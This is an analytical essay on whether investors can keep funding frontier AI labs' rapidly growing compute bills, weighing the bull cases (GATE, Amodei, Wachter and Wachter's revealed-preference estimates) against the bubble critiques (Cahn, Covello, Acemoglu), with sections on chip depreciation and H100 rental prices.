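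However, Anthropic's prospectus supports the $6.8 billion total. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. To reach the total, it would have needed to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, a modest increase from $2.0 billion in the third.

There is no equally good split for OpenAI in 2025. If research took the same 60% share as at Anthropic, it would have cost nearly $10 billion, about twice Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024. But the share could easily have been lower, because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

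The two companies' bills are also not quite comparable. Both sell their models directly and through cloud companies. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for the computing behind its cloud sales, whereas OpenAI, until 2026, took 20% of the revenue and its partner, Microsoft, paid for the computing. Including the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%.

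Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent more in the third quarter than in the previous two quarters combined.

| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion |
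| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $2.4 billion, if the year's total was $6.8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion |

(The separate figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are worked out from Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute expense in the second quarter.)

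Part of the latest jump in spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing. Anthropic needed capacity quickly and rented some of it under short-term commitments. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus describes these as costing "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's bill. If it cost, for example, 50% more than long-term capacity, the quarter's computing would have cost $8.2 billion in total at long-term prices. Prices had also been rising across the market, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that an hour on an AI chip had become about 30% more expensive that year. Anthropic expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it comes online, so the quarter's spending probably overstates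 how fast its computing needs are growing.

Most of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went to research and development, as in 2025, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research compute must therefore have cost more than $4.5 billion in six months, compared with $4.1 billion in all of 2025. The low share for customers is surprising because revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, while the total compute bill had nearly quadrupled.

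These figures offer another rough check on the forecast of a billion-dollar run. Final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of research spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. The same share at Anthropic would be at least $450 million to $1 billion in the first half of 2026, possibly spread over several models. Its compute bill has grown a lot since. OpenAI has more to spend. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 amount. It looks likely that a single final run will cost more than $1 billion at rental prices by the start of 2027, though that would still be a small part of either lab's budget.

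### The bill compared with private investment

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23 billion on compute in 2025. Quid estimates private AI investment in the United States that year at $285.9 billion, and PitchBook estimates it at $209 billion. The two companies' compute spending was equal to 8% of Quid's total or 11% of PitchBook's.

In 2025, investors put roughly ten times as much into American AI companies as the two labs spent on computing of every kind. Customers paid for part of that $23 billion in computing, so the labs did not need all of it from investors. (By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs equaled 58% of its revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.) The supply of private capital for AI in the United States did not limit frontier training in 2025.

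The comparison makes the labs' costs look easier to cover than they are, however, because most of that money went to other companies, such as drug developers. The labs' largest rounds of 2025 totaled $53 billion, and the compute bill was 43% of that. Investors could choose to move money from other AI companies to the labs, as they did in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic's compute spending is also rising as a share of the money AI startups raise. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, it will spend about $29 billion on compute in 2026, which with OpenAI's $50 billion makes $79 billion. AI startups had raised about $427 billion by the end of September, according to PitchBook, and would reach about $498 billion for the year if they raised as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. The two labs' compute spending would then equal 16% of the money raised, up from 11% in 2025, even though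 investment would have more than doubled.

If the bills grow for one more year at the rates Epoch AI has measured, threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic, they would total about $265 billion in 2027. That is more than all American AI startups raised in 2025, by PitchBook's count, and over half of what they are on course to raise in 2026. A bill growing this much faster than funding can go from a small share of it to more than investors can supply within a few years, so the 8% share is weak evidence about 2028. The bill may not keep growing at that rate, though, and revenue may cover more of it.

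A year's compute bill also excludes what the labs have committed to pay later. Nolan reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion of committed spending, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That is almost forty times what both labs spent on compute in 2025, although the payments are spread over many years.

Besides private investment, debt can also fund AI labs. It lets them spend more than their funding rounds alone would allow, as long as lenders expect the revenue to arrive. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing connected with Anthropic's build-out, and lenders agreed to much of it before the company's revenue grew sharply in 2026.

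## The view that investors will keep paying

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute bill would reach about $265 billion in 2027 if it kept growing at its recent pace. People who expect investors to keep paying such bills argue that AI could do so much of the world's paid work that spending trillions of dollars a year on it would be reasonable. They add that the big technology companies would not be spending so much unless they expected a huge gain in productivity, and that none of these companies can risk stopping while its rivals continue.

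### The size of the prize

Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, according to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025). Suppose AI did a tenth of their work at half the price. Customers would pay $2.5 trillion a year for it, more than three times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capex in 2026. (The tenth and the half are invented, but neither requires AI to replace most workers.)

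Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy that can be used to work out how much investment such a prize would justify. It runs as a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and data centers, and for research that makes chips and software more efficient.
2. The extra compute lets AI do more kinds of work. Some of it trains more capable models, and the rest runs large numbers of "digital workers".
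3. Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce the economy's output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

In Epoch AI's simulations, economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. An economy normally can't add workers much faster than its population grows, but the economist Ben Golub, who reviewed Epoch's model, describes AI as turning labor into something an economy can accumulate, as it does machines.

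The program then searches for the path of investment that gives people the most consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Full automation is so valuable that reaching it sooner justifies early spending that earns little. With the default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output.

The five largest hyperscalers spent $381 billion on capex that year. Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, but this barely changed the result. Adding a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks cut the optimal level of investment to around 15% of world output, still about forty times what the hyperscalers spent. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation, taxes or the cost of robots, or may see a flaw in the model. They think the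 results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But Epoch AI itself had listed a similar figure, nearly $20 trillion a year, among the model's unrealistic predictions.

One reason for the gap is that, in the model, a single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, chooses all investment. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), explains that Epoch AI did this to avoid guessing how AI markets will be organized. The planner counts everyone's gains and never has to repay a loan, whereas investors in a lab receive only what the lab can charge. If several labs sell similar AI models, competition could leave most of the gains with customers. GATE also assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. It is reasonable evidence that AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year in investment, but much weaker evidence that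 investors would get their money back.

### Forecasts of trillions a year

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the AI industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". He estimated how much computing capacity the industry was building, assumed the amount would roughly triple each year, and priced each gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

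| Year | Capacity | Cost at Amodei's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 gigawatts | $100–225 billion |
| 2027 | 30–40 gigawatts | $300–600 billion |
| 2028 | 100 gigawatts | $1.0–1.5 trillion |
| 2029 | 300 gigawatts | $3.0–4.5 trillion |

At these prices, the industry's annual spending would not reach $2 trillion until 2029. But Amodei's prices are for a year's use, and somebody has to pay for the data centers up front. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and equip, so 100 gigawatts would cost $3.8 trillion.

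Amodei finds it hard to see how AI companies' revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars a year before 2030. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. GATE raises much the same question about investors in general.

Amodei answered that a company has to order its compute a year or two ahead and can't be sure when the revenue will arrive. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualized revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute to match, and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. A lab that invests a year too early may therefore not survive, even though the same mistake would only waste some of a social planner's money.

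So far Anthropic's revenue has grown more than tenfold a year, to about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Amodei still expects the growth in spending to level off eventually, because compute is tripling every year and he thinks even an economy transformed by AI might grow only 10% to 20%.

Forecasts this large have been right before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that by about 2030 a single training cluster (the linked chips that train one model) would cost more than $1 trillion and use over a fifth of the electricity that the United States then produced. He also forecast total AI investment worldwide of about $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, more than $1 trillion in 2027 and $8 trillion in 2030.

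He argued that every tenfold increase in AI investment had so far earned the necessary returns, and that investors would keep paying as long as this continued. He expected a company like Google or Microsoft to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026. Microsoft could get there, he suggested, by selling a $100-a-month AI add-on to a third of Office's 350 million paying users, which would bring in about $140 billion a year.

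His spending forecast for 2026 now looks too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year is $720 billion to $740 billion. Some of that is unrelated to AI, but subtracting the roughly $150 billion they spent in 2022, before the boom, leaves at least $570 billion, without counting any other company or country.

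The forecast for 2027 also looks plausible. The investment bank Jefferies reported in November 2026 that analysts expected the same four companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). It is too early to judge the trillion-dollar cluster.

Aschenbrenner was right about how much companies would be willing to spend, which many people in 2024 would have found absurd. His accuracy about spending is weaker evidence that the spending will pay off. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and such new hardware has had little time to earn anything. Lenders have also become more nervous. Jefferies noted that the extra interest on corporate bonds and the price of insuring against default had both risen noticeably, and its strategist Christopher Wood thought the AI spending race might peak in 2026.

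### What the spending implies

Economists sometimes infer people's beliefs from how they spend money, an approach called revealed preference. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply this approach to the capital spending of the five hyperscalers, asking how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the spending.

They start with the rule that a company buys equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost. They assume that investors in AI demand a return of 15% a year and that the hardware lasts four years, so it loses a quarter of its value each year. The last dollar of hardware must therefore earn 40 cents a year. If AI becomes more productive, hardware earns more than that, and companies buy more until the return on the last dollar falls back to 40 cents.

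How much more they buy depends on how output responds to capital. Wachter and Wachter use a standard formula:

output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

With this formula, the amount of capital companies want rises in proportion to productivity. If they want three times as much hardware, they must believe productivity has tripled.

The hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out, so the total stock was worth $620 billion. Say the companies then decided that they wanted *m* times as much. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they would have to pay for:

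- replacing worn-out equipment in the first year: 0.25 × $620 billion
- expanding the stock: (*m* − 1) × $620 billion
- replacing worn-out equipment in the larger stock for three more years: 0.75 × *m* × $620 billion

Actual and forecast capex for those four years adds up to $2,452 billion. Setting the three costs equal to that total gives:

*m* = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies are therefore investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen about 2.7-fold. If the true gain is smaller, the investments lose money. Forecasts have risen since the paper came out in June 2026, and using the latest figures for the four companies that Jefferies covers raises the estimate to about 2.8-fold.

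Jessica Wachter stressed in a call with subscribers that the 2.7 figure applies only to the AI sector (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, 2026). She compared the effect on the whole economy, assuming no further gains, with that of the 1990s information technology boom.

The paper also includes a separate 50% chance, in each of 2029 and 2030, that AI-sector productivity jumps another 2.7-fold.

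| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The GDP figures come from multiplication. AI starts at about $3 of every $100 of output, and three 2.7-fold rises take it to about $8, then $22, then $60, while the rest of the economy stays the same size.

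The last column matters most for whether investors will keep paying. In the moderate scenario the companies were right about the 2.7-fold gain, yet their capex falls to $441 billion a year, 60% below the $1,090 billion forecast for 2027, because once they have finished expanding they only need to replace what wears out. In the transformative scenario capex settles about 9% above the 2027 level. Only the singularity scenario, which has a one in four probability, leads to spending far above the 2027 level. The argument therefore supports the current level of spending much better than years of further growth.

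The probabilities represent ignorance, since the spending data end in 2027. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, treats the two higher scenarios as unlikely extremes and the moderate one as the most useful for decisions, although the coin tosses give the higher two a combined probability of 75%.

A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes the companies are right to invest, so it can't be evidence that they are. Telecom companies in the late 1990s laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers then needed, and applying the same method to their spending would also have implied a large productivity gain. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and write that if the gain never comes, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". Jessica Wachter defends the assumption by arguing that America's largest companies have mostly invested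 well over the past 20 years.

The result also depends on investors still demanding the same return. If that return had fallen from 15% to 10%, companies would want about 22% more hardware with no change in productivity, and the implied gain would drop from 2.7-fold to 2.2-fold. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, gone up.

Investors in the labs have shown similar confidence, more than doubling Anthropic's valuation between its two funding rounds of early 2026. But the valuation reflects only what those investors expected, and they could be wrong, as could the hyperscalers.

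Even excessive optimism could leave the economy with a lasting increase in capital. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which temporary optimism raises share prices and investment. If the optimism lasts until the economy has built up enough capital, the larger capital stock can sustain itself even after share prices fall. If the correction comes sooner, the economy gradually returns to where it began. Shareholders who bought at the top lose money in both cases, so even the better outcome could make it harder for labs to raise their next round.

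### The fear of falling behind

Some executives admit that they may be spending too much but consider spending too little the greater risk. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (NBC DFW). In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the bigger risk (Fortune (2025)). He argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be badly placed in what he considers the most important technology in history.

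The four hyperscalers' combined capex plans for 2026 rose from around $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta raised the lower end of its capex range that month, even though AI spending and legal settlements were squeezing its profit and its free cash flow, the cash left after capex.

A small example shows why this can be rational for each company and bad for all of them. Two companies share $100 billion in profit, and each can spend $20 billion on extra data centers. If only one does, it takes $80 billion of the profit. The table shows what one company has left after paying for any data centers.

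| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Company spends | $60 billion | $30 billion |

Each company does better by spending, whatever its rival does. But when both spend, each ends up with $30 billion instead of $50 billion, and their shareholders have paid $40 billion for nothing. Rivalry is therefore a good basis for predicting capex in this market, but it would be wrong to take that capex as a sign of future profits.

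*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes the same point about the hyperscalers, whose capex is partly defensive, and gives a condition for when such spending pays:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + operating costs + required return × capital invested

For $20 billion of hardware that lasts four years, costs $1 billion a year to run and has to return 10%, the right-hand side is $5 billion + $1 billion + $2 billion, or $8 billion a year. A company may meet this condition by taking customers from a rival, but the industry can meet it only if customers spend more in total.

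Rivalry also weakens the argument from revealed preference, because capex driven by fear of rivals shows less about how productive the companies expect AI to be. Wachter and Wachter tried to address this by repeating their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so even a company that expected to win the whole market would need a large gain. But at most one of the five companies can be the only survivor, so some of them would be building data centers for customers they will never have.

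Competition can push AI labs to spend more than is best for their investors but still less than is best for the public. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines how often competing labs release new AI models. In its model, labs release more often than would maximize their joint profit, because each gains partly by taking customers from its rivals, but less often than a social planner would choose. For example, when a release costs 0.6% of annual revenue, competing labs release four models a year, while the planner would choose six.

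Rivalry also does not guarantee that spending will keep rising. In economic models of such races, a company that falls behind may invest more to catch up, or less because the prize has shrunk. If one big spender cut back, the others would have less reason to fear being left behind, and spending growth could slow as quickly as it sped up.

In February 2026 Pichai argued that the spending was already paying off, citing surging demand for Google's cloud services (Fortune (2026)), although he has also said that the boom has "elements of irrationality" (Gulf News' *AI boom or bubble*). Cloud demand is better evidence for this than fear of rivals because customers are paying for the capacity. But some of those customers are AI labs, including Anthropic, so part of the demand will last only as long as investors or the labs' own customers keep paying.

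Spending to compete with rivals is also safer for Alphabet or Meta than for an independent lab, which has no advertising profits to cover the losses from a mistake.

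## The view that spending has outrun what AI can earn

Critics of the boom think customers will never pay enough to cover the price of AI chips before the chips go out of date, which happens within a few years. Fear of rivals can keep companies buying the hardware anyway. But if the critics are right, AI investment is a bubble, and investors will eventually stop paying. The labs would then have to cut back while the cost of training is still rising.

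In a July 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), the investor and writer Paul Kedrosky contrasted railways, which last a century, with AI data centers, which need new hardware every few years. In March 2026 he told the journalist Derek Thompson that there was "no question" AI was a bubble (Thompson, 2026, *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*). Kedrosky doesn't think AI is useless, but he argues that companies making sensible decisions can still build far too much between them. For example, each builder hopes to be one of the few survivors, and property developers see a hyperscaler as a very safe tenant.

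Thompson used to think that AI spending was rising faster than revenue possibly could. He changed his mind in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue doubled in two months. He also discussed whether the growth was a "sugar high" that would fade once most software engineers had adopted AI. It had not faded by the third quarter, when Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $68 billion, but one lab's sales are small compared with the cost of the hardware.

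### How much the hardware has to earn

A standard formula gives the revenue that would justify a given amount of spending:

yearly revenue = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / (1 − o)

Here K is the hardware spending, r is the yearly return investors require, L is the chips' useful life in years, and o is the share of revenue spent on other costs, such as electricity and staff. Everything before the last division is the formula for repaying a loan in equal yearly installments.

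Goldman Sachs projects $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, $581 billion of it in the United States. To recover $1 trillion over five years with a 10% annual return, investors need $264 billion a year. If other costs take 40% of revenue, customers have to pay $440 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, customers have to pay $670 billion a year.

| Useful life | Yearly revenue needed at a 10% return | At a 15% return |
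|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $670 billion | $730 billion |
| 5 years | $440 billion | $497 billion |
| 6 years | $383 billion | $440 billion |

The formula's result is a little too high because it treats all the spending as short-lived. If $300 billion of the $1 trillion went into buildings and power connections that last 15 years, the five-year figure would fall to about $370 billion.

In other ways it is too optimistic. It covers only one year's spending, and companies plan to spend at least as much again in 2027. If they spent $1 trillion every year, they would eventually have five years' worth of hardware running at once and would need $2.2 trillion a year in revenue. That is close to the $2.5 trillion customers would pay if AI did a tenth of the world's paid work at half the price. If chips lasted three years, the companies would need slightly less, $2.0 trillion a year, but customers would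 get only three fifths as much computing.

The formula also assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first. If its earnings fell by 28% a year, about the rate at which AI chips have lost value, the same $1 trillion of hardware with a five-year life would need $720 billion of revenue in the first year and about $190 billion in the fifth. Most of the revenue would have to come early, before many customers have worked out how to use AI.

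Labs also use many of their chips for research, which earns nothing directly, so revenue from the chips that serve customers has to cover the cost of both. Training is therefore especially vulnerable in a crash, because a lab short of money can cut research and keep the chips that bring in revenue.

Other analysts get very different totals because they ask different questions. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would need to earn an extra $1.42 trillion in 2028–2030 to get a 15% return on their 2026 and 2027 computing investments, according to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026). The investment manager PIMCO calculated in 2025 that $200 billion of servers could handle 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year if each paid $20 a month. That is what the servers could earn at full capacity, whereas under the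 formula they would need to earn only $88 billion a year over a five-year life.

### Cahn's missing revenue

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, has been asking since September 2023 where the revenue is. His method is simpler than the formula and leaves out the required return. In *AI's $200B Question*, he started with $50 billion in annual sales of Nvidia's GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. He doubled it to cover the energy and other costs of a data center, then doubled it again to leave a 50% margin for the companies selling AI products. One year's chips therefore had to bring in $200 billion over their lifetime. Even after he assumed generous AI revenues for the big technology companies, $125 billion was missing.

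By June 2024, the revenue AI needed to justify the spending had tripled, and the shortfall was $500 billion. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* warned that the bubble was "reaching a tipping point". Cahn's latest update, *AI's $1.5T Question*, came out in July 2026.

| Date of estimate | Lifetime revenue needed for one year's hardware | Per year, if the hardware lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
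| September 2023 | $200 billion | $40 billion |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $120 billion |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $168 billion |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $300 billion |

Cahn's headline numbers are the revenue that one year's hardware must bring in over its lifetime, though they are easily mistaken for yearly figures. He calculates his gaps by subtracting a single year's revenue from that lifetime requirement. This is a fair comparison if spending stays level, because the industry would then need to earn that amount every year. When spending is growing fast, it makes the gap look too large, because most of the hardware is new and has had little time to bring in revenue.

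Cahn's first estimate implied that AI companies needed about $40 billion of revenue a year to pay for the hardware of 2023. Anthropic alone now brings in well over that, whereas OpenAI, the leading lab in 2023, had about $1 billion of yearly revenue at the time. The leading labs' sales have therefore grown much faster than Cahn's requirement, which rose 7.5-fold. Cahn acknowledges this, writing that AI coding has made the path to paying for data centers clearer and that "we should all stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth.

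But the same sales can't pay for every year's hardware at once. Cahn puts the total requirement since ChatGPT's launch at roughly $3 trillion, or about $600 billion a year over five years. Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate would cover 11% of that yearly amount. Cahn expects his method to underestimate the requirement from now on, because memory prices have soared and more of the spending goes on chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

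Sales of AI products leave out some of what the hardware earns. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Epoch AI cites outside estimates that this took about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. The income appears as advertising revenue. It doesn't help Anthropic or OpenAI pay for training, but it makes Meta's spending less dependent on selling AI.

### Whether the customers are making money

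Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, questioned the economics of AI in a widely read 2024 report. According to Lichtenberg (2026), he then gave the industry 18 months to two years to show results. In June 2026, he said in the Goldman Sachs podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026) that he had underestimated how many consumers would use AI. He had also expected hyperscalers to cut capital spending if their shares lagged the market, but they increased it when their shares did lag.

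Even so, Covello was at least as skeptical about the economics as before. Most consumers use free versions, so he thinks the outcome depends on whether businesses make or save money with AI. He said many businesses were losing more on it than two years earlier, often because they had used AI agents on badly organized data. In surveys, ordinary employees also report less benefit than their executives expected, though he noted that employees may fear for their jobs and executives want to defend their investments.

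Covello also worries that chipmakers are taking the profits. In the earlier semiconductor cycles he covered, chip companies did well when their customers did well, but this time they are thriving at their customers' expense. In August 2026 he still thought chip companies were the only ones in the AI supply chain making money (Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the AI Investment Landscape* (2026)).

His own bank's September report is more favorable. It describes a growing consensus among investors that the cloud companies can earn good, perhaps better than expected, returns on their 2023 to 2025 capex. Investors' doubts are now about the much larger sums of 2026 and 2027. According to the report, however, computing currently sells for well above the bank's long-term price assumption, so the older hardware may be benefiting from a temporary shortage.

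George Lee, who co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute and often debates Covello, replied in the podcast that businesses need more time. The independent AI labs took about three years to reach a level of revenue that took the cloud companies 15 to 17. But Lee agrees that AI can't repay the $7 trillion to $8 trillion he expects companies to spend if it only takes over existing profits. It has to create new kinds of business, and competition may pass much of the gain to consumers.

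The economist Daron Acemoglu is more pessimistic. He estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points in total over ten years. He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work people do, and assumed that using it would be worthwhile for 23% of that within the decade, or 4.6% of all work. If AI cuts the cost of that work by about 15%, the saving is 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7%.

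In a $31 trillion economy, 0.7% is about $217 billion a year. Goldman Sachs expects $581 billion to go into American AI in 2026. Using the same formula and a five-year life, that investment alone would need $255 billion a year. If Acemoglu is right, American businesses could not pay that much without losing money on AI, though consumers and foreign customers could cover part of it.

The estimate is very sensitive to the 23%. If AI were worth using for all of the 20%, with the same savings, the gain would be 3%, or about $930 billion a year. Acemoglu's evidence on savings came from early chatbots and similar tools, before agents that work through long tasks became popular in late 2025. He also left out new products and scientific discoveries. Anthropic's sales are already running at almost a third of the $217 billion he expected after ten years. This suggests that his figure is too low but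 doesn't prove it, because many of Anthropic's customers are abroad and some may be paying for AI that doesn't yet save them anything.

### How long the accounts assume chips last

Companies spread the cost of a machine over its expected useful life, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, for which depreciation is $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming the longer life raises reported profit, although the company paid the same price for the same chip.

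Hyperscalers mostly depreciate servers over five or six years, and several have lengthened the period. *The Useful Life Question*, a newsletter article, reports that Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022 and expected the change to add about $3.7 billion to the next year's operating income. Oracle went from four years to five in 2023 (The Star, *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year*, 2025). In January 2025, Meta went from five years to five and a half, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion (Hudson Labs, *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*). In July 2026, Microsoft again extended the lifespans it assumes for its data centers (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, 2026).

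In January 2025, the same month as Meta's extension, Amazon cut the useful life of some servers from six years to five, adding $1.4 billion to the year's depreciation (Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in one quarter. Amazon's explanation, quoted in Behind the Balance Sheet, a newsletter on company accounts, was that technology was advancing faster, particularly in AI. Both companies may be right about their own machines, since Meta uses its chips itself while Amazon has to satisfy cloud customers who want new ones.

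Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks the lives companies assume for AI hardware are far too long. He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or about $59 billion a year. In an article discussed by Fortune (2026), the investment manager Chris Brightman argues that a chip's real life ends when its revenue no longer covers its yearly share of the purchase price, its running costs and the return investors require. He says AI hardware lasts much less by that test than the five or six years in the accounts.

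Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, sees a problem in how accountants handle changes to the companies' estimates, though he or she does not find the estimates themselves unreasonable. Suppose a company has depreciated the $40,000 chip over four years and, after two, decides it will last six. It has $20,000 left to spread over four more years, so the annual charge drops from $10,000 to $5,000. If it had assumed six years from the start, the annual charge would be $6,667. Profits therefore look too good for a while after an extension, even if the new estimate is right.

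None of this changes how much cash the companies have. In the required-revenue formula, L is how long a chip can earn money, regardless of the period the accounts use.

### What the chips earn as they age

Chips rarely wear out in three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud business kept Nvidia's P100 until nine years after its launch, and Microsoft kept the V100 for eight. On one research cluster with 1,056 newer chips, technicians had to replace only six, a rate of less than 1% a year. But Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early, while the accounts spread its cost evenly over the years.

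Rental prices are better evidence of what an old chip is worth. In 2024 Cahn predicted that better chips would quickly lower the value of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, and that competition among cloud companies would push prices toward the cost of running the machines. He looked right for more than a year. Then demand from AI agents and money raised by the labs caused a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026.

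The table also includes prices from *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). Only prices from the same measure are directly comparable.

| Date | Measure | Price of an H100 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 |
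| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 |
| August 2026 | Ornn, cloud rental | $2.69 |
| September 2026 | Ornn, cloud rental | $3.28 |
| October 2026 | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 |

The prices swing a lot. Ornn's moved between the mid-$2 range and over $3 within 30 days, and in October the typical advertised price was $3.53, 29% above the transaction index. Still, the oldest H100s bring in substantial income after four years.

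By a rough calculation, an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour and in use 80% of the time earns about $19,200 a year. If it costs $4,800 a year to run and has two years left, a buyer who wants a 10% return could pay about $25,000 for it. If the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 four years ago, a company that depreciates them over six years would still value them at $13,300, a cautious figure next to the $25,000. But if the rental price halved, the chip would be worth only about $8,300, and the critics would be right that the accounts overvalue it.

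(Apart from the rental price, these inputs are invented.)

Prices for other chips are less encouraging. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the typical list price of the oldest group of chips fell 40% between October 2024 and November 2026, to $1.06 an hour. Over the same period, the price of chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and that of the newest group rose to $5.45, so customers will pay several times as much for a new chip as for an old one.

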